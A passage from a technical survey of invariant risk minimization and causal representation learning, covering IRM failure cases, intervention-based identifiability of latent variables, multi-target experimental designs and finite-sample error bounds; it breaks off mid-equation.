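For 100 environment-dependent dimensions and ε = 2, this bound is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. It is so small because a point in 100 dimensions typically lies about 10 units from its mean, with very little variation, and the balls have a radius of 14.1. The exact probability that a point falls outside the ball around its own mean is even smaller, about one in 80 million.

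This has almost no effect on a penalty. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to p², and V-REx would penalise the variance of the misclassification rates, which is at most p²/4, or about 3 in a trillion. The predictor has a lower error than the invariant one on the few points outside the balls, so the training objective may even favour it. A dataset of realistic size would probably contain no such points.

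A new environment can easily fall outside the balls. If its mean is far enough from every μ_e and every −μ_e, the predictor matches ordinary training on all but a small fraction q of the new data. Suppose the correlation between Z_e and the label also reverses, with a new mean such as −(μ₁ + μ₂ + … ). If the reversal is strong enough and ordinary training had found a rule that worked in every training environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 0.975 − q. An exact mirror image of one training environment would do no harm, because its mean, −μ_e, lies at the centre of a ball.

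The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly optimises the objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. The representation changes abruptly at the surface of each ball, and Rosenfeld and colleagues report no experiment in which a network learned anything similar. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on low training error and a low penalty.

One reply is that the construction needs a region that the training environments don't cover. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* observes that it relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise where they are. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, every environment, including the test one, contains all four combinations of digit group and colour, so there is no such region. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered every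 possible environment, ordinary training would do about as well as IRM. But Colored MNIST covers only the possible values of the two bits, which is much easier than covering the possible environments, and ordinary training reached 17% there.

### Choosing which quantity should be invariant

Both penalties assume that the relation from features to outcome is the stable one. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, published in October 2026, distinguishes three causal structures, each with its own invariance condition.

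| Causal structure | What should be the same in every environment |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the features | The distribution of the features given the outcome |
| Features cause the outcome, and a hidden factor affects the features | The distribution of the outcome given the features |
| The outcome has both causes and effects among the features, and a hidden factor affects the outcome and its effects | The overall distribution of the features |

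In a hospital, for instance, symptoms may follow the first pattern because a disease causes them, and vital signs may follow the third because unrecorded severity affects both the vital signs and the diagnosis.

These conditions can contradict one another. Suppose that a digit's group (high or low) and its label agree 75% of the time, and that a second environment contains more high digits. If the label is a noisy copy of the digit's group and 80% of the digits in the second environment are high, 75% of high digits still have the high label, but the share of high digits among images with the high label rises from 75% to 92%. IRM's condition therefore keeps the digit as a feature, whereas matching the features given the label discards it. If the digit is instead generated from the label and 80% of the labels are high, the first percentage rises to 92% and the second stays at 75%, so IRM's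 condition discards the digit and matching the features given the label keeps it. The third condition discards the digit in both cases.

In Colored MNIST the digit groups are nearly balanced, so shape satisfies all three conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features given the label could solve the task as well as IRM does. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer IRM's condition.

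*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* lets the data choose. Its method, SaCRL, measures how badly a representation violates each condition with a statistic that is zero only if two variables are independent. For the two conditions with a "given", it first uses regression to remove the effect of the given variable. It then combines the three violations V₁, V₂ and V₃ into one penalty,

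−(1/β) log(e^(−βV₁) + e^(−βV₂) + e^(−βV₃)),

and adds this to the prediction error in the worst environments. The penalty is a smooth version of the smallest violation. If the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, their weights in the gradient are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.28 at β = 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0 at β = 50. Training begins with a small β and gradually raises it. Committing to the smallest violation from the start reduced the rate of correct choices from 89% to 79.5% in one simulation, since early estimates are noisy.

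The method assumes that a good predictor can satisfy the right condition, but that satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information. This requires enough environments, and they must differ in ways that separate the three conditions. The misleading feature T from the previous section has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments, so it satisfies all three conditions.

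On simulated data from three environments, the method chose the correct structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 samples in total. With two environments, its choices were unstable. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a statistical test rejected all three conditions for every choice of training styles, so the method could only report the condition that came closest.

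On Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2% in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. It beat the other methods but did worse than guessing, even with its penalty weight chosen using test accuracy. The paper attributes IRM's poor result to enforcing the condition for the wrong structure, but this is doubtful because shape satisfies IRM's condition too. Arjovsky and colleagues had obtained 66.9% with IRMv1 on a very similar task. The new experiment used only 5,000 images per environment and gave all the methods the same training budget, so the gap between the two IRM results more likely reflects data and tuning.

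### Repairs and what they assume

The most direct fix for the two-bit failure is to test more than rescaling. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested allowing w to be nonlinear, which should eliminate more misleading predictors with fewer environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proposes accepting a representation if refitting w as any function reduces the error in each environment by no more than some tolerance. Sampling error makes the tolerance necessary, but it must be small. In the two-bit example, a full refit reduces the misleading predictor's error by only 0.001 in one environment and 0.007 in the other, so a tolerance of 0.01 would accept it. The paper calls a practical version of this test an open challenge.

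The same paper describes a defence of IRM, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, in which Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that IRM can beat ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially in the values they contain. They also bound the number of samples needed when the gradient condition has to hold only approximately. Their analysis addresses sampling error, but a predictor that passes the gradient test exactly, like the one in the two-bit example, also passes an approximate version.

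Another repair is to combine invariance with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation may keep about the data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach, mainly for classification tasks in which the invariant features contain everything the data can reveal about the label. Suppose that an animal's shape determines its species. A representation that keeps both shape and background then satisfies IRM's constraint, because the background adds nothing to the prediction once the shape is known. The bottleneck favors dropping the background, since shape alone predicts equally well with less information. The paper's guarantees hold for linear classifiers and require limits on how far the invariant features shift.

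The bottleneck helps less if the environment-dependent feature adds information about the label in training. Colour adds such information in Colored MNIST because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit, so the invariance condition still has to remove it. The feature T is harder to remove because it satisfies the invariance condition and improves accuracy. A bottleneck that only breaks ties between equally accurate representations would keep it.

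Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the penalty with three separate steps. They first recover the latent variables, up to simple transformations, with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into latent variables and reconstruct it. They then identify which latent variables directly cause the outcome, and train a predictor on those alone. Because the steps are separate, the method avoids IRM's nested optimisation problem. Lu and colleagues prove that the predictor generalises to new environments even when the representation and the predictor are both nonlinear. They note that an earlier reformulation of IRM as a game between environments also allowed nonlinear functions but guaranteed invariance only in training.

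The guarantee requires the distribution of the latent variables, given the outcome and the environment, to belong to a general exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian and allows the variables to depend on one another. It also requires that there are no hidden common causes, and that the mixing function and the relation between the outcome and its direct causes stay the same in every environment. The Gaussian features in Theorem 6.1 belong to an exponential family, so the failure of a penalty there does not show that the data are uninformative. A method that models how the latent variables change between environments uses information that a penalty on prediction errors ignores.

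## Recovering latent variables from interventions on one variable at a time

An intervention changes the whole distribution of the data, so a biologist who wants to recover the latent variables themselves can use more information than a predictor's errors. If each intervention acts on a single latent variable, a finite number of interventions can be enough to recover every latent variable, even when the mixing function is unknown.

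### What one intervention changes

The joint density of the latent variables is a product with one factor per variable,

p(z) = p₁(z₁ | parents of Z₁) × … × p_d(z_d | parents of Z_d).

An intervention on Zᵢ replaces the i-th factor and leaves the others alone. The density of the data at x = g(z) equals p(z) times a factor for how much g stretches or compresses space near z. That factor is the same in every environment, so it cancels when we divide the density in one environment by the density in another:

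p̃_X(x) / p_X(x) = p̃ᵢ(zᵢ | parents of Zᵢ) / pᵢ(zᵢ | parents of Zᵢ).

With enough data, one can estimate the left side without knowing anything about g. The right side depends only on Zᵢ and its parents, or on Zᵢ alone if both environments come from hard interventions on Zᵢ.

Suppose that one hard intervention gives Zᵢ a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and another changes only the mean, to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is then zᵢ − ½. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of images from the two environments learns the correct log-odds that an image came from the second, it has learned Zᵢ up to a shift.

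### Two linear latent variables

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two latent variables and a linear mixing function. With the labels swapped so that Z₁ is the cause, it is

Z₁ := noise with variance 1
Z₂ := −Z₁ + noise with variance 1
X₁ = 2Z₁ − 2Z₂
X₂ = −Z₁ + 2Z₂

where all the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. An intervention now reduces the variance of Z₁ to ¼. The log-density of the data changes by −1.5(x₁ + x₂)² plus a constant. The change involves only the sum X₁ + X₂, which is equal to Z₁, so comparing the two environments recovers Z₁ up to scale.

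The two environments do not determine Z₂. A model with latent variables Z₁ and Z₁ + Z₂, a different mixing function and no arrow between the variables fits both environments as well as the model with Z₁ and Z₂. The sum Z₁ + Z₂ is the noise term of Z₂, which is independent of Z₁ in both environments. More samples would not help, because the two models produce identical distributions.

A hard intervention on Z₂ distinguishes it from the rival variable Z₁ + Z₂. Suppose the intervention replaces Z₂ with independent noise of variance 1. Z₂ is then uncorrelated with Z₁, and the only combination of X₁ and X₂ that is uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂ is, up to scale, X₁ + 2X₂, which equals 2Z₂. The rival Z₁ + Z₂ has a covariance of 1 with Z₁, whereas a hard intervention on Z₁ + Z₂ would have made that covariance zero.

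The second intervention would not have been enough on its own. Squires and colleagues report that intervening only on the effect reveals the graph, but that preliminary computations suggest the remaining parameters are still ambiguous. A rotation confirms this ambiguity in our example. The variables (Z₁ + 2Z₂)/√5 and (Z₂ − 2Z₁)/√5 are also independent with variance 1 when the laboratory intervenes on Z₂. Without an intervention, the second new variable equals the first plus independent noise of variance 1. The new variables therefore form a valid model with the same graph and a hard intervention on the effect, even though each is a mixture of the true variables.

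### One intervention for every latent variable

Squires and colleagues prove that if the causal model and the mixing are both linear, data without interventions plus data from one hard intervention on each latent variable are enough to determine the graph and the variables up to order and scale. This holds for any number of latent variables, so 100 of them require 101 environments. There must be at least as many measured variables as latent ones, but researchers don't have to know how many latent variables there are or which one each intervention changed.

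The proof uses precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. When an intervention acts on one variable, the difference between the precision matrices with and without the intervention has rank 1 if the target has no parents and rank 2 otherwise. The algorithm starts with the rank-1 differences, which identify the variables at the top of the graph. It then removes those directions and repeats the step with the differences that have become rank 1, moving down the graph. The ranks also provide a partial check on the assumptions, because a difference of rank 3 or more means the environment changed more than one mechanism.

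Fewer than d interventions are not enough in general. For any smaller number, Squires and colleagues construct models and intervention targets for which even the order of causes and effects stays ambiguous. If the latent variables were directly observed, d − 1 interventions would be enough in the worst case, so the unknown mixing requires one more. Because d is a worst-case bound, some models may need fewer interventions, and other assumptions can change the number required.

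*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to cases with more latent variables than measured ones, if the noise is not Gaussian. One hard intervention per latent variable is again sufficient, and necessary in the worst case. The covariances no longer determine the answer in these cases, so the method has to use higher-order statistics.

It may not be possible in practice to intervene on one latent variable at a time. Squires and colleagues suggest treating cells with small molecules, which would each need to disrupt a single cellular mechanism. They don't expect every molecule to be that selective, and propose filtering out those that aren't. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object that an experimenter who does not yet know the latent variables has no obvious way to target just one of them.

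### Nonlinear mixing

A linear mixing function is implausible for images, and several papers allow nonlinear mixing but make stronger assumptions about something else. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) compares its results with two of these. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) allows any causal model but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial and the interventions to set each latent variable to a constant. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing function but requires a linear Gaussian causal model.

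The polynomial assumption helps because it leaves only a linear transformation and a shift to undo. If an intervention fixes Z₁ while the other latent variables vary freely, a linear combination that stays constant in that environment cannot contain any of the others, so it must be Z₁ up to scale and shift. In the Gaussian case, the log-density ratio between two environments is always a quadratic function of the latent variables, whatever the mixing function, so the differences between precision matrices become useful again.

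von Kügelgen and colleagues drop both restrictions. For two latent variables, they prove that one environment without interventions and one hard intervention on each variable are still enough, up to order and a nonlinear change of scale within each variable. The difficult part of the proof is that nobody has said which intervention acted on which variable. If a rival model assigns the two interventions the wrong way round, its variables can in principle be arbitrary blends of the true ones. The theorem excludes this with a genericity condition, which fails only if the original and the altered mechanisms match each other in a very particular way.

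With d variables there are d! − 1 wrong assignments, or 119 for five variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable is still enough, but they could prove identifiability only with two different hard interventions on each, which requires 2d environments. The environment without interventions is then unnecessary. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) also uses two hard interventions per variable, but compares the gradients of the log-densities instead of the densities.

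The proof with two interventions uses the density-ratio argument from the start of this section. The ratio must be strictly increasing or decreasing in Zᵢ, so that each value of the ratio corresponds to one value of the variable. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian satisfies this condition. Changing only the variance does not, because for a Gaussian with mean 0 the ratio is then the same at −1 and 1. If the two interventions on a variable give it the same density over a range of values, and this is true of more than one variable, those variables can be mixed nonlinearly within that range without changing the data.

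The theorem also assumes that the laboratory knows which two datasets share a target, but not what that target is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have in mind a single experimental set-up run with two different settings. The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent, for interventions on single variables, to knowing the targets apart from their labels, as Ng and colleagues show.

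In simulations with two latent variables and 50 randomly generated models, von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted a separate neural network for each possible combination of graph and intervention targets. The network with the correct combination usually gave the highest likelihood on new data, and only that network recovered the latent variables well. Fitting every combination becomes impractical even for a moderate number of variables.

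Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventions could remove the remaining change of scale, because every intervention on the true variables corresponds to one on the same number of rescaled variables. But the change of scale is harmless for some purposes. For example, it doesn't affect the strength of a causal link if we measure strength by how much the joint distribution changes when the effect receives an independent copy of the cause. In the linear example, the strength of the link from Z₁ to Z₂ is half a bit, whatever the units of Z₁ and Z₂.

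### Soft interventions and surrounding parents

A soft intervention leaves some of the parents' influence in place, so the data may not be enough to separate a variable from its parents. Suppose that, in the linear example, the laboratory can only change the coefficient of Z₁ in the equation for Z₂ from −1 to −½. For any number c, the variable Z₂ + cZ₁ obeys an equation of the same form, with coefficient c − 1 before the intervention and c − ½ after it. It has the same parent and the same noise as Z₂, and the intervention still changes only its mechanism, so the data cannot distinguish it from Z₂.

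A hard intervention gives the true variable a coefficient of exactly zero and the new variable a coefficient of c, so c must be 0. But this argument assumes the intervention was hard, which we cannot confirm from the data, because soft interventions could explain the same data with any c. We have to know from the experiment itself that the treatment removed every influence of the parents.

The ambiguity disappears for some variables, depending on their children. Suppose Z₁ causes Z₂ and Z₂ causes Z₃. Soft interventions on Z₂ produce changes in the data that depend only on Z₁ and Z₂, while those on Z₃ produce changes that depend only on Z₂ and Z₃. Z₂ can be isolated because it is the only variable common to both. Z₃ remains mixed with Z₂ because it has no children to provide a second comparison.

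Jin and Syrgkanis call this the surrounded-node ambiguity, a notion from earlier work by Varıcı and colleagues. A parent of Zᵢ surrounds it if that parent is also a parent of every child of Zᵢ. Zᵢ can then be recovered only as a blend of itself and its surrounding parents. A variable with parents but no children is therefore never recovered on its own. Such variables are the final effects in the system, and in a study of disease they may be the ones of most interest.

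Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the graph and the variables are identifiable up to this ambiguity for any causal model and any smooth, invertible mixing function. The result requires enough different soft interventions on each variable and knowledge of which ones share a target. They also prove that the ambiguity is unavoidable under these conditions, even though a soft intervention can come arbitrarily close to a hard one, for example by reducing a coefficient to 0.001.

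Squires and colleagues show that, in the linear case, a single soft intervention per variable reveals which variables are ancestors of which, but not which links are direct. In the chain from Z₁ to Z₂ to Z₃, replacing Z₂ by Z₂ + cZ₁ makes Z₃ appear to depend directly on Z₁. In the equation for Z₃, the ratio of the coefficient of Z₁ to that of the new variable is always −c. But one intervention gives only two versions of that equation, which are too few to rule out a constant ratio by coincidence. Further soft interventions on Z₃ would show that the direct link from Z₁ is spurious.

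Soft interventions that change only the noise are weaker still. If the laboratory changes the noise variance of Z₁ in one environment and of Z₂ in another, Z₁ and Z₁ + Z₂ remain independent of each other in every environment, so a model with no arrows fits all the data. Montagna and Locatello could recover the whole graph from changes in the noise because they observed the variables directly. When the mixing function is unknown, the noise terms can be mistaken for the latent variables.

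### Environments that change every mechanism

Environments can act on several variables at once. For linear models with linear mixing, Jin and Syrgkanis prove that d environments are enough to recover the graph exactly and the variables up to their surrounding parents, even if every coefficient changes in every environment. The noise terms must have different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian, and the coefficients must vary in enough directions.

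Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating independent non-Gaussian sources, first recovers the noise terms in each environment as linear combinations of the data. The noise term for Zᵢ combines Zᵢ and its parents, with weights that vary between environments. If Zᵢ has three parents, these combinations lie in a four-dimensional space, and four sufficiently different environments are enough to span it. Since no variable has more than d − 1 parents, d such environments are enough for any variable. A variable without parents gives the same combination in every environment, up to scale, so the algorithm can identify these variables and start with them.

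Interventions on single variables are less efficient than general environments, because each one supplies new coefficients for only one equation. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the number of single-variable soft interventions needed for the same result grows, in the worst case, with the square of d, the number of latent variables. By comparison, ten general environments are enough for ten latent variables. In simulations with five to ten latent variables, their algorithm recovered the exact graph about 80% of the time.

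Ng and colleagues extend the idea to any smooth, invertible mixing function. Each latent variable must be a nonlinear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Their method uses derivatives of the log-density. The second derivative with respect to two different variables is zero everywhere if and only if those variables are independent given all the others, which reveals an undirected network of links. To find directions, the method looks for a variable with no children. Such a variable Zᵢ enters the log-density only through

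−(zᵢ − fᵢ(parents))² / 2σ²,

so the second derivative with respect to zᵢ is the constant −1/σ². For a variable with children, it generally varies. The method can therefore find a childless variable, remove it and repeat. In a linear Gaussian model all these second derivatives are constant, so the functions must be nonlinear.

The drawback is that this requires more environments. The condition for recovering the network alone requires 2d + m + 1 environments, where d is the number of latent variables and m is the number of links between them. That is nine for a chain of three variables and 66 for ten variables all linked to one another. Finding the directions of the links requires still more environments. The derivatives also have to change in linearly independent ways at every value of the latent variables.

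The table collects these results. A base environment is one without interventions, and d is the number of latent variables.

| Result | Environments | Causal model | Mixing function | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Base and one hard intervention per variable | Linear | Linear | Order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Base and one soft intervention per variable | Linear | Linear | Direct and indirect causes not distinguished |
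| Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues | One intervention per variable that sets it to a constant | Any | Polynomial | Order, scale and shift |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Base and one hard intervention per variable | Linear Gaussian | Any | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, d = 2 | Base and one hard intervention per variable | Any, with genericity | Any | Order and nonlinear scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues; Varıcı and colleagues | Two hard interventions per variable | Any | Any | Order and nonlinear scale |
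| Jin and Syrgkanis | Several soft interventions per variable, grouped by target | Any | Any | Blending with surrounding parents |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | d general environments | Linear, non-Gaussian | Linear | Blending with surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | More than 2d + m + 1 general environments | Nonlinear with Gaussian noise | Any | Blending with surrounding parents |

"Any" still means smooth and, for the mixing function, invertible. Each row also has technical conditions that require the environments to differ sufficiently.

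### Invariances that need not be causal

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* argues that many of these theorems rely on some group of latent variables being invariant across datasets, and presents 30 existing results as special cases.

An intervention on Zᵢ leaves two things unchanged. One is the joint distribution of the other variables that are not effects of Zᵢ. The other is the gradient of the log-density in every coordinate except those of Zᵢ and its parents, because the intervention changes only one factor of the density. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, an intervention on Z₂ does not change the distribution of Z₁, so comparing the data with and without the intervention recovers Z₁. An intervention on Z₃ does not change the joint distribution of Z₁ and Z₂, so the same comparison recovers the pair, but as a block in which the two may still be mixed. Two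 interventions on the same variable isolate it directly, as in the results of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

These results do not require the change between environments to be a real intervention. The paper demonstrates this by simulating a chain of three variables and changing the middle one in a way that makes no causal sense. Z₂ receives a new distribution that does not depend on Z₁, while Z₃ still depends on the old value of Z₂. The joint distribution of Z₁ and Z₃ therefore stays the same. A network trained to keep the invariant part recovered Z₁ and Z₃ as a block, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, and retained almost nothing about Z₂ (0.07). A method of this kind would work equally well on a change of equipment that happened to leave the right distributions unchanged.

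The framework requires that no blend with a variable outside the group has the same invariance. Its results depend heavily on this condition, which can fail. The paper uses the two invariances above to derive that one soft intervention per variable recovers every variable separately, if the causal order of the targets is known. In the linear example, however, an intervention on Z₁ leaves the gradient in the Z₂ coordinate unchanged even if we replace Z₂ by Z₂ + cZ₁. Both versions fit one soft intervention on each variable, so the result can hold only for models that the condition restricts further. It does not remove the ambiguity that Jin and Syrgkanis found.

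### Finding the variables without finding the graph

According to *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, recovering the latent variables requires different assumptions from recovering the causal graph that connects them. An invariance may identify the variables whatever its origin, but finding the graph requires either real interventions or a restriction on the form of the causal model.

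Suppose that someone has all three variables in the simulated chain and mistakes the artificial change to Z₂ for a real intervention. They would wrongly conclude that Z₂ does not cause Z₃, because the distribution of Z₃ did not change. A real intervention on Z₂ would normally have changed it.

Two hard interventions on each variable are enough to recover both the graph and the variables. With soft interventions, according to the paper, one can generally recover only the ancestral relations. Jin and Syrgkanis's recovery of exact graphs does not contradict this, because their results require more environments, or more varied ones, than a single soft intervention per variable provides.

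Alternatively, one can assume that each variable is an invertible function of the sum of a term that depends on its parents and independent noise. Applying an unknown invertible transformation to each variable separately preserves this form. Once the variables are identified up to such transformations, existing methods for this class of models can usually find the causal arrows from a single environment. The linear Gaussian case is an exception because data on two variables fit an arrow in either direction.

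Even if the variables can be recovered only in blocks, we can still study how the blocks affect one another. The paper notes that, under mild conditions, a causal model of the blocks predicts the same effects of interventions on whole blocks as the detailed model does. A biologist may find it useful to know that one group of processes drives another, even if the processes within each group remain mixed.

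### Why the impossibility result does not apply

The theorems above are compatible with the impossibility result of Bing and colleagues, which only requires a rival representation to predict an outcome Y correctly. Under the theorems, a rival has to reproduce the distribution of X in every environment and explain each change as an intervention of the assumed kind on its own variables.

The linear example shows that a network can predict Y well without separating the latent variables. Suppose that Y = Z₂ + noise, and a network represents the data by Z₁ and Z₁ + Z₂. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives Z₂, so the network can predict Y as accurately as the noise allows under any intervention on the latent variables. Comparing prediction errors therefore cannot reveal that the second coordinate mixes Z₁ and Z₂. But when the laboratory makes a hard intervention on Z₂, the two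 coordinates become correlated. No hard intervention on either coordinate alone would produce this change, so the distribution of X alone is enough to rule out the representation.

Invariant risk minimization requires one relation from features to outcome to hold in all environments. The theorems in this section instead use a different invariance for each comparison, and recover a variable from both what changed and what did not. An intervention on Z₁ is useful here because it leaves the mechanism of Z₂ unchanged, and vice versa.

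*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* includes outcome prediction in its framework because the error of the best predictor stays the same when the environment changes neither the noise in Y nor its relation to its causes. This invariance covers only the causes of Y as a group. The wrong group can also easily satisfy it, because a predictor's error does not depend on coordinates it gives zero weight. The framework's condition on blends therefore fails unless something else restricts the representation. This agrees with the result of Bing and colleagues.

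Each approach can fail in a different kind of experiment. Predicting an outcome from its causes can still work when a drug disturbs five processes at once, as long as the drug does not act on the outcome directly, but such a drug violates the single-target assumption behind most of the theorems here. A drug that acts only on the outcome breaks the invariance that outcome prediction relies on. However, if the outcome is itself one of the latent variables, this is the kind of intervention that helps to recover them.

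## Fewer environments, several targets at once, and finite samples

With one target per intervention, a study of 100 latent variables needs 101 environments in the worst case. Interventions that act on several latent variables at once can reduce the count to roughly the logarithm of the number of variables, because each variable can then be distinguished by the combination of environments that change it.

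### Designs that separate every pair of variables

A design lists the variables that each environment intervenes on. It is strongly separating if, for every pair of variables, one environment intervenes on the first but not the second and another intervenes on the second but not the first. The following design is strongly separating for six variables and uses four environments.

| Environment | Intervenes on | Leaves alone |
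|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ | Z₄, Z₅, Z₆ |
| 2 | Z₁, Z₄, Z₅ | Z₂, Z₃, Z₆ |
| 3 | Z₂, Z₄, Z₆ | Z₁, Z₃, Z₅ |
| 4 | Z₃, Z₅, Z₆ | Z₁, Z₂, Z₄ |

Each variable has a list of the environments in which it is intervened on, such as {1, 2} for Z₁ and {1, 3} for Z₂. Strong separation means that no variable's list contains another's. Adding a variable with the list {1} would violate this condition, because every intervention on it would also target Z₁.

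The number of variables that K environments can separate is therefore the size of the largest collection of lists of environments in which no list contains another. By Sperner's theorem, the collection of all lists with half the environments (rounded down if K is odd) has this maximum size. Four environments give 6 lists and ten give 252. Nine environments are enough for 100 variables, while eight can separate only 70.

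A simpler method numbers the variables in binary. For each digit, one environment intervenes on all the variables with a 1 in that place, and another on all those with a 0. This takes 2⌈log₂ d⌉ environments for d variables, or 16 for 252. That number is an upper limit on how many are needed, although *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the minimum. The paper's own example separates three variables with three environments, where the formula gives four.

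Researchers first studied such designs for observed variables. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) proves that when some variables are unobserved, a design must be strongly separating to reveal which observed variables are ancestors of which.

The reduction in environments depends on large interventions. If each variable is targeted in four of the nine environments, each intervention acts on about 44 of the 100 variables. Smaller interventions, with at most five targets each, require more environments. A variable targeted in just one environment must be the only target there, so it is more efficient to target each variable twice. Targeting 100 variables twice each, five at a time, takes 40 environments. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) gives a lower bound for observed variables under a weaker kind of separation, in which, for each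 pair of variables, some environment intervenes on exactly one of the two. With n variables and at most k targets per intervention, the worst case takes at least (n/k) log n interventions, with the logarithm to base ne/k. For 100 variables and five targets, that is 24 interventions.

The intervention targets can be chosen at random. If each environment intervenes on each variable independently with probability ½, 43 environments strongly separate 100 variables at least 95% of the time.

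### Looking for combinations that stand still

Bing, Ninad and colleagues use strong separation to recover latent variables from a linear mixture, for any causal model. Their interventions set the targets to constants, and they need no observational data. In their example, Z₁ causes Z₂ and both cause Z₃. Each of the three environments fixes two latent variables, so only one varies. After linear mixing, all three measured variables usually vary in every environment.

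The method searches for linear combinations of the measurements that vary in as few environments as possible. A combination of Z₁ and Z₂ is constant only in environments where both are fixed. Strong separation guarantees an environment where Z₁ is fixed but Z₂ is not, so the combination varies in more environments than Z₁ does. Bing, Ninad and colleagues prove that if a linear representation has no more varying coordinates than the true one, on average over the environments, then it matches the true one up to the order and scale of the coordinates.

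In simulations with up to 30 latent variables and 100,000 samples per environment, recovery was almost perfect as measured by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each estimate with a true variable and averages the absolute correlations. Only scores very close to 1 indicate good recovery. If the latent variables are independent with equal variance, an estimate can give a second variable nearly half as much weight as the first and still have a correlation of 0.9 with the first.

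These simulations do not test the logarithmic count of environments, because each environment varied only one latent variable, so they needed as many environments as variables. With six latent variables, the method needed about 100,000 samples per environment to separate them and 200,000 for a perfect score. There was no measurement noise, so a few samples would be enough to show which combinations stay constant. The method therefore probably needs so much data because of its training procedure, which uses gradient descent to minimise a smooth approximation to the number of varying coordinates.

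### Intersecting spaces when the targets are unknown

In March 2026, Lee, Jin and Aragam proposed an estimator for multi-target interventions in *Beyond identifiability* and bounded its error for a finite number of samples. The model is linear throughout:

X = BZ, Z = AᵀZ + ν.

The mixing matrix B has one column b_j for each latent variable, and the columns are linearly independent. A holds the causal coefficients, and the independent noise terms ν may be Gaussian or not. An intervention silences its targets by removing both their causes and their noise. All variables are centred at zero, so a silenced variable is always zero. The design must be strongly separating, but the researchers do not need to know which latent variables each environment silences.

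In environment 1 of the table, only Z₄, Z₅ and Z₆ are still active, so every observation is a combination of b₄, b₅ and b₆. The data fill a three-dimensional space, which is also the column space of their covariance matrix. The estimator compares these spaces across environments and then turns to the graph:

1. *Targets.* For each group of environments, compute the dimension of the space that their column spaces share. It equals the number of variables active in all of them. In the table's design, single environments have dimension 3, pairs have dimension 1 and larger groups have dimension 0. Each pair of environments therefore has exactly one active variable in common, and this determines the whole design apart from the names of the variables.
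2. *Mixing matrix.* For each variable, intersect the column spaces of the environments in which it is active. Z₁ is active in environments 3 and 4, whose spaces share only the line through b₁. If Z₂ were active whenever Z₁ was, the intersection would contain b₂ as well, and this is what strong separation rules out. Once B is known up to order and scale, inverting it gives Z.
3. *Causal graph.* Compare two datasets without interventions in which the noise has different scales.

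The number of groups in the first step doubles with each added environment, but ten environments are enough for up to 252 variables and produce only 1,023 groups.

The third step solves the generalised eigenvalue problem Σ₁t = λΣ₂t, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the latent variables at the two noise scales. Each solution t gives the weights for combining the latent variables into a single noise term, up to scale. In the earlier example, where Z₂ := −Z₁ + noise, if both noise variances are 1 at the first scale, and at the second they are 2 for Z₁ and 1 for Z₂, the solutions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first means that Z₁ is a noise term, so it has no parents. The second means that Z₁ + Z₂ is a noise term, so Z₂ equals −Z₁ plus noise.

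If both variances had doubled in the second dataset, Σ₂ would be 2Σ₁ and every vector would solve the equation, so the comparison would be uninformative. The theorem therefore requires that no two latent variables have the same ratio of noise variances between the datasets. At most one ratio can equal 1, so the noise variance of every latent variable, except possibly one, must change by a different factor while all the causal coefficients stay the same. Lee and colleagues note that a 2015 method for single-cell data used a similar condition.

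The three steps identify the latent variables, the mixing matrix and the graph, up to order and scale, together with the targets. Lee and colleagues collect data at both noise scales in every environment, but with unlimited data the steps require the second scale only in the environment without interventions. For 252 latent variables, the steps then require 12 conditions, instead of the 253 needed with single targets. No method can improve on this logarithmic growth in the worst case, even when researchers observe the variables and know the targets.

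### Error bounds for a finite sample

Suppose there are n samples spread evenly over the environments, and p measured variables. With probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), the estimate B̂ satisfies

‖B̂ − BD‖ / √d ≲ √(r log(pn) / n),

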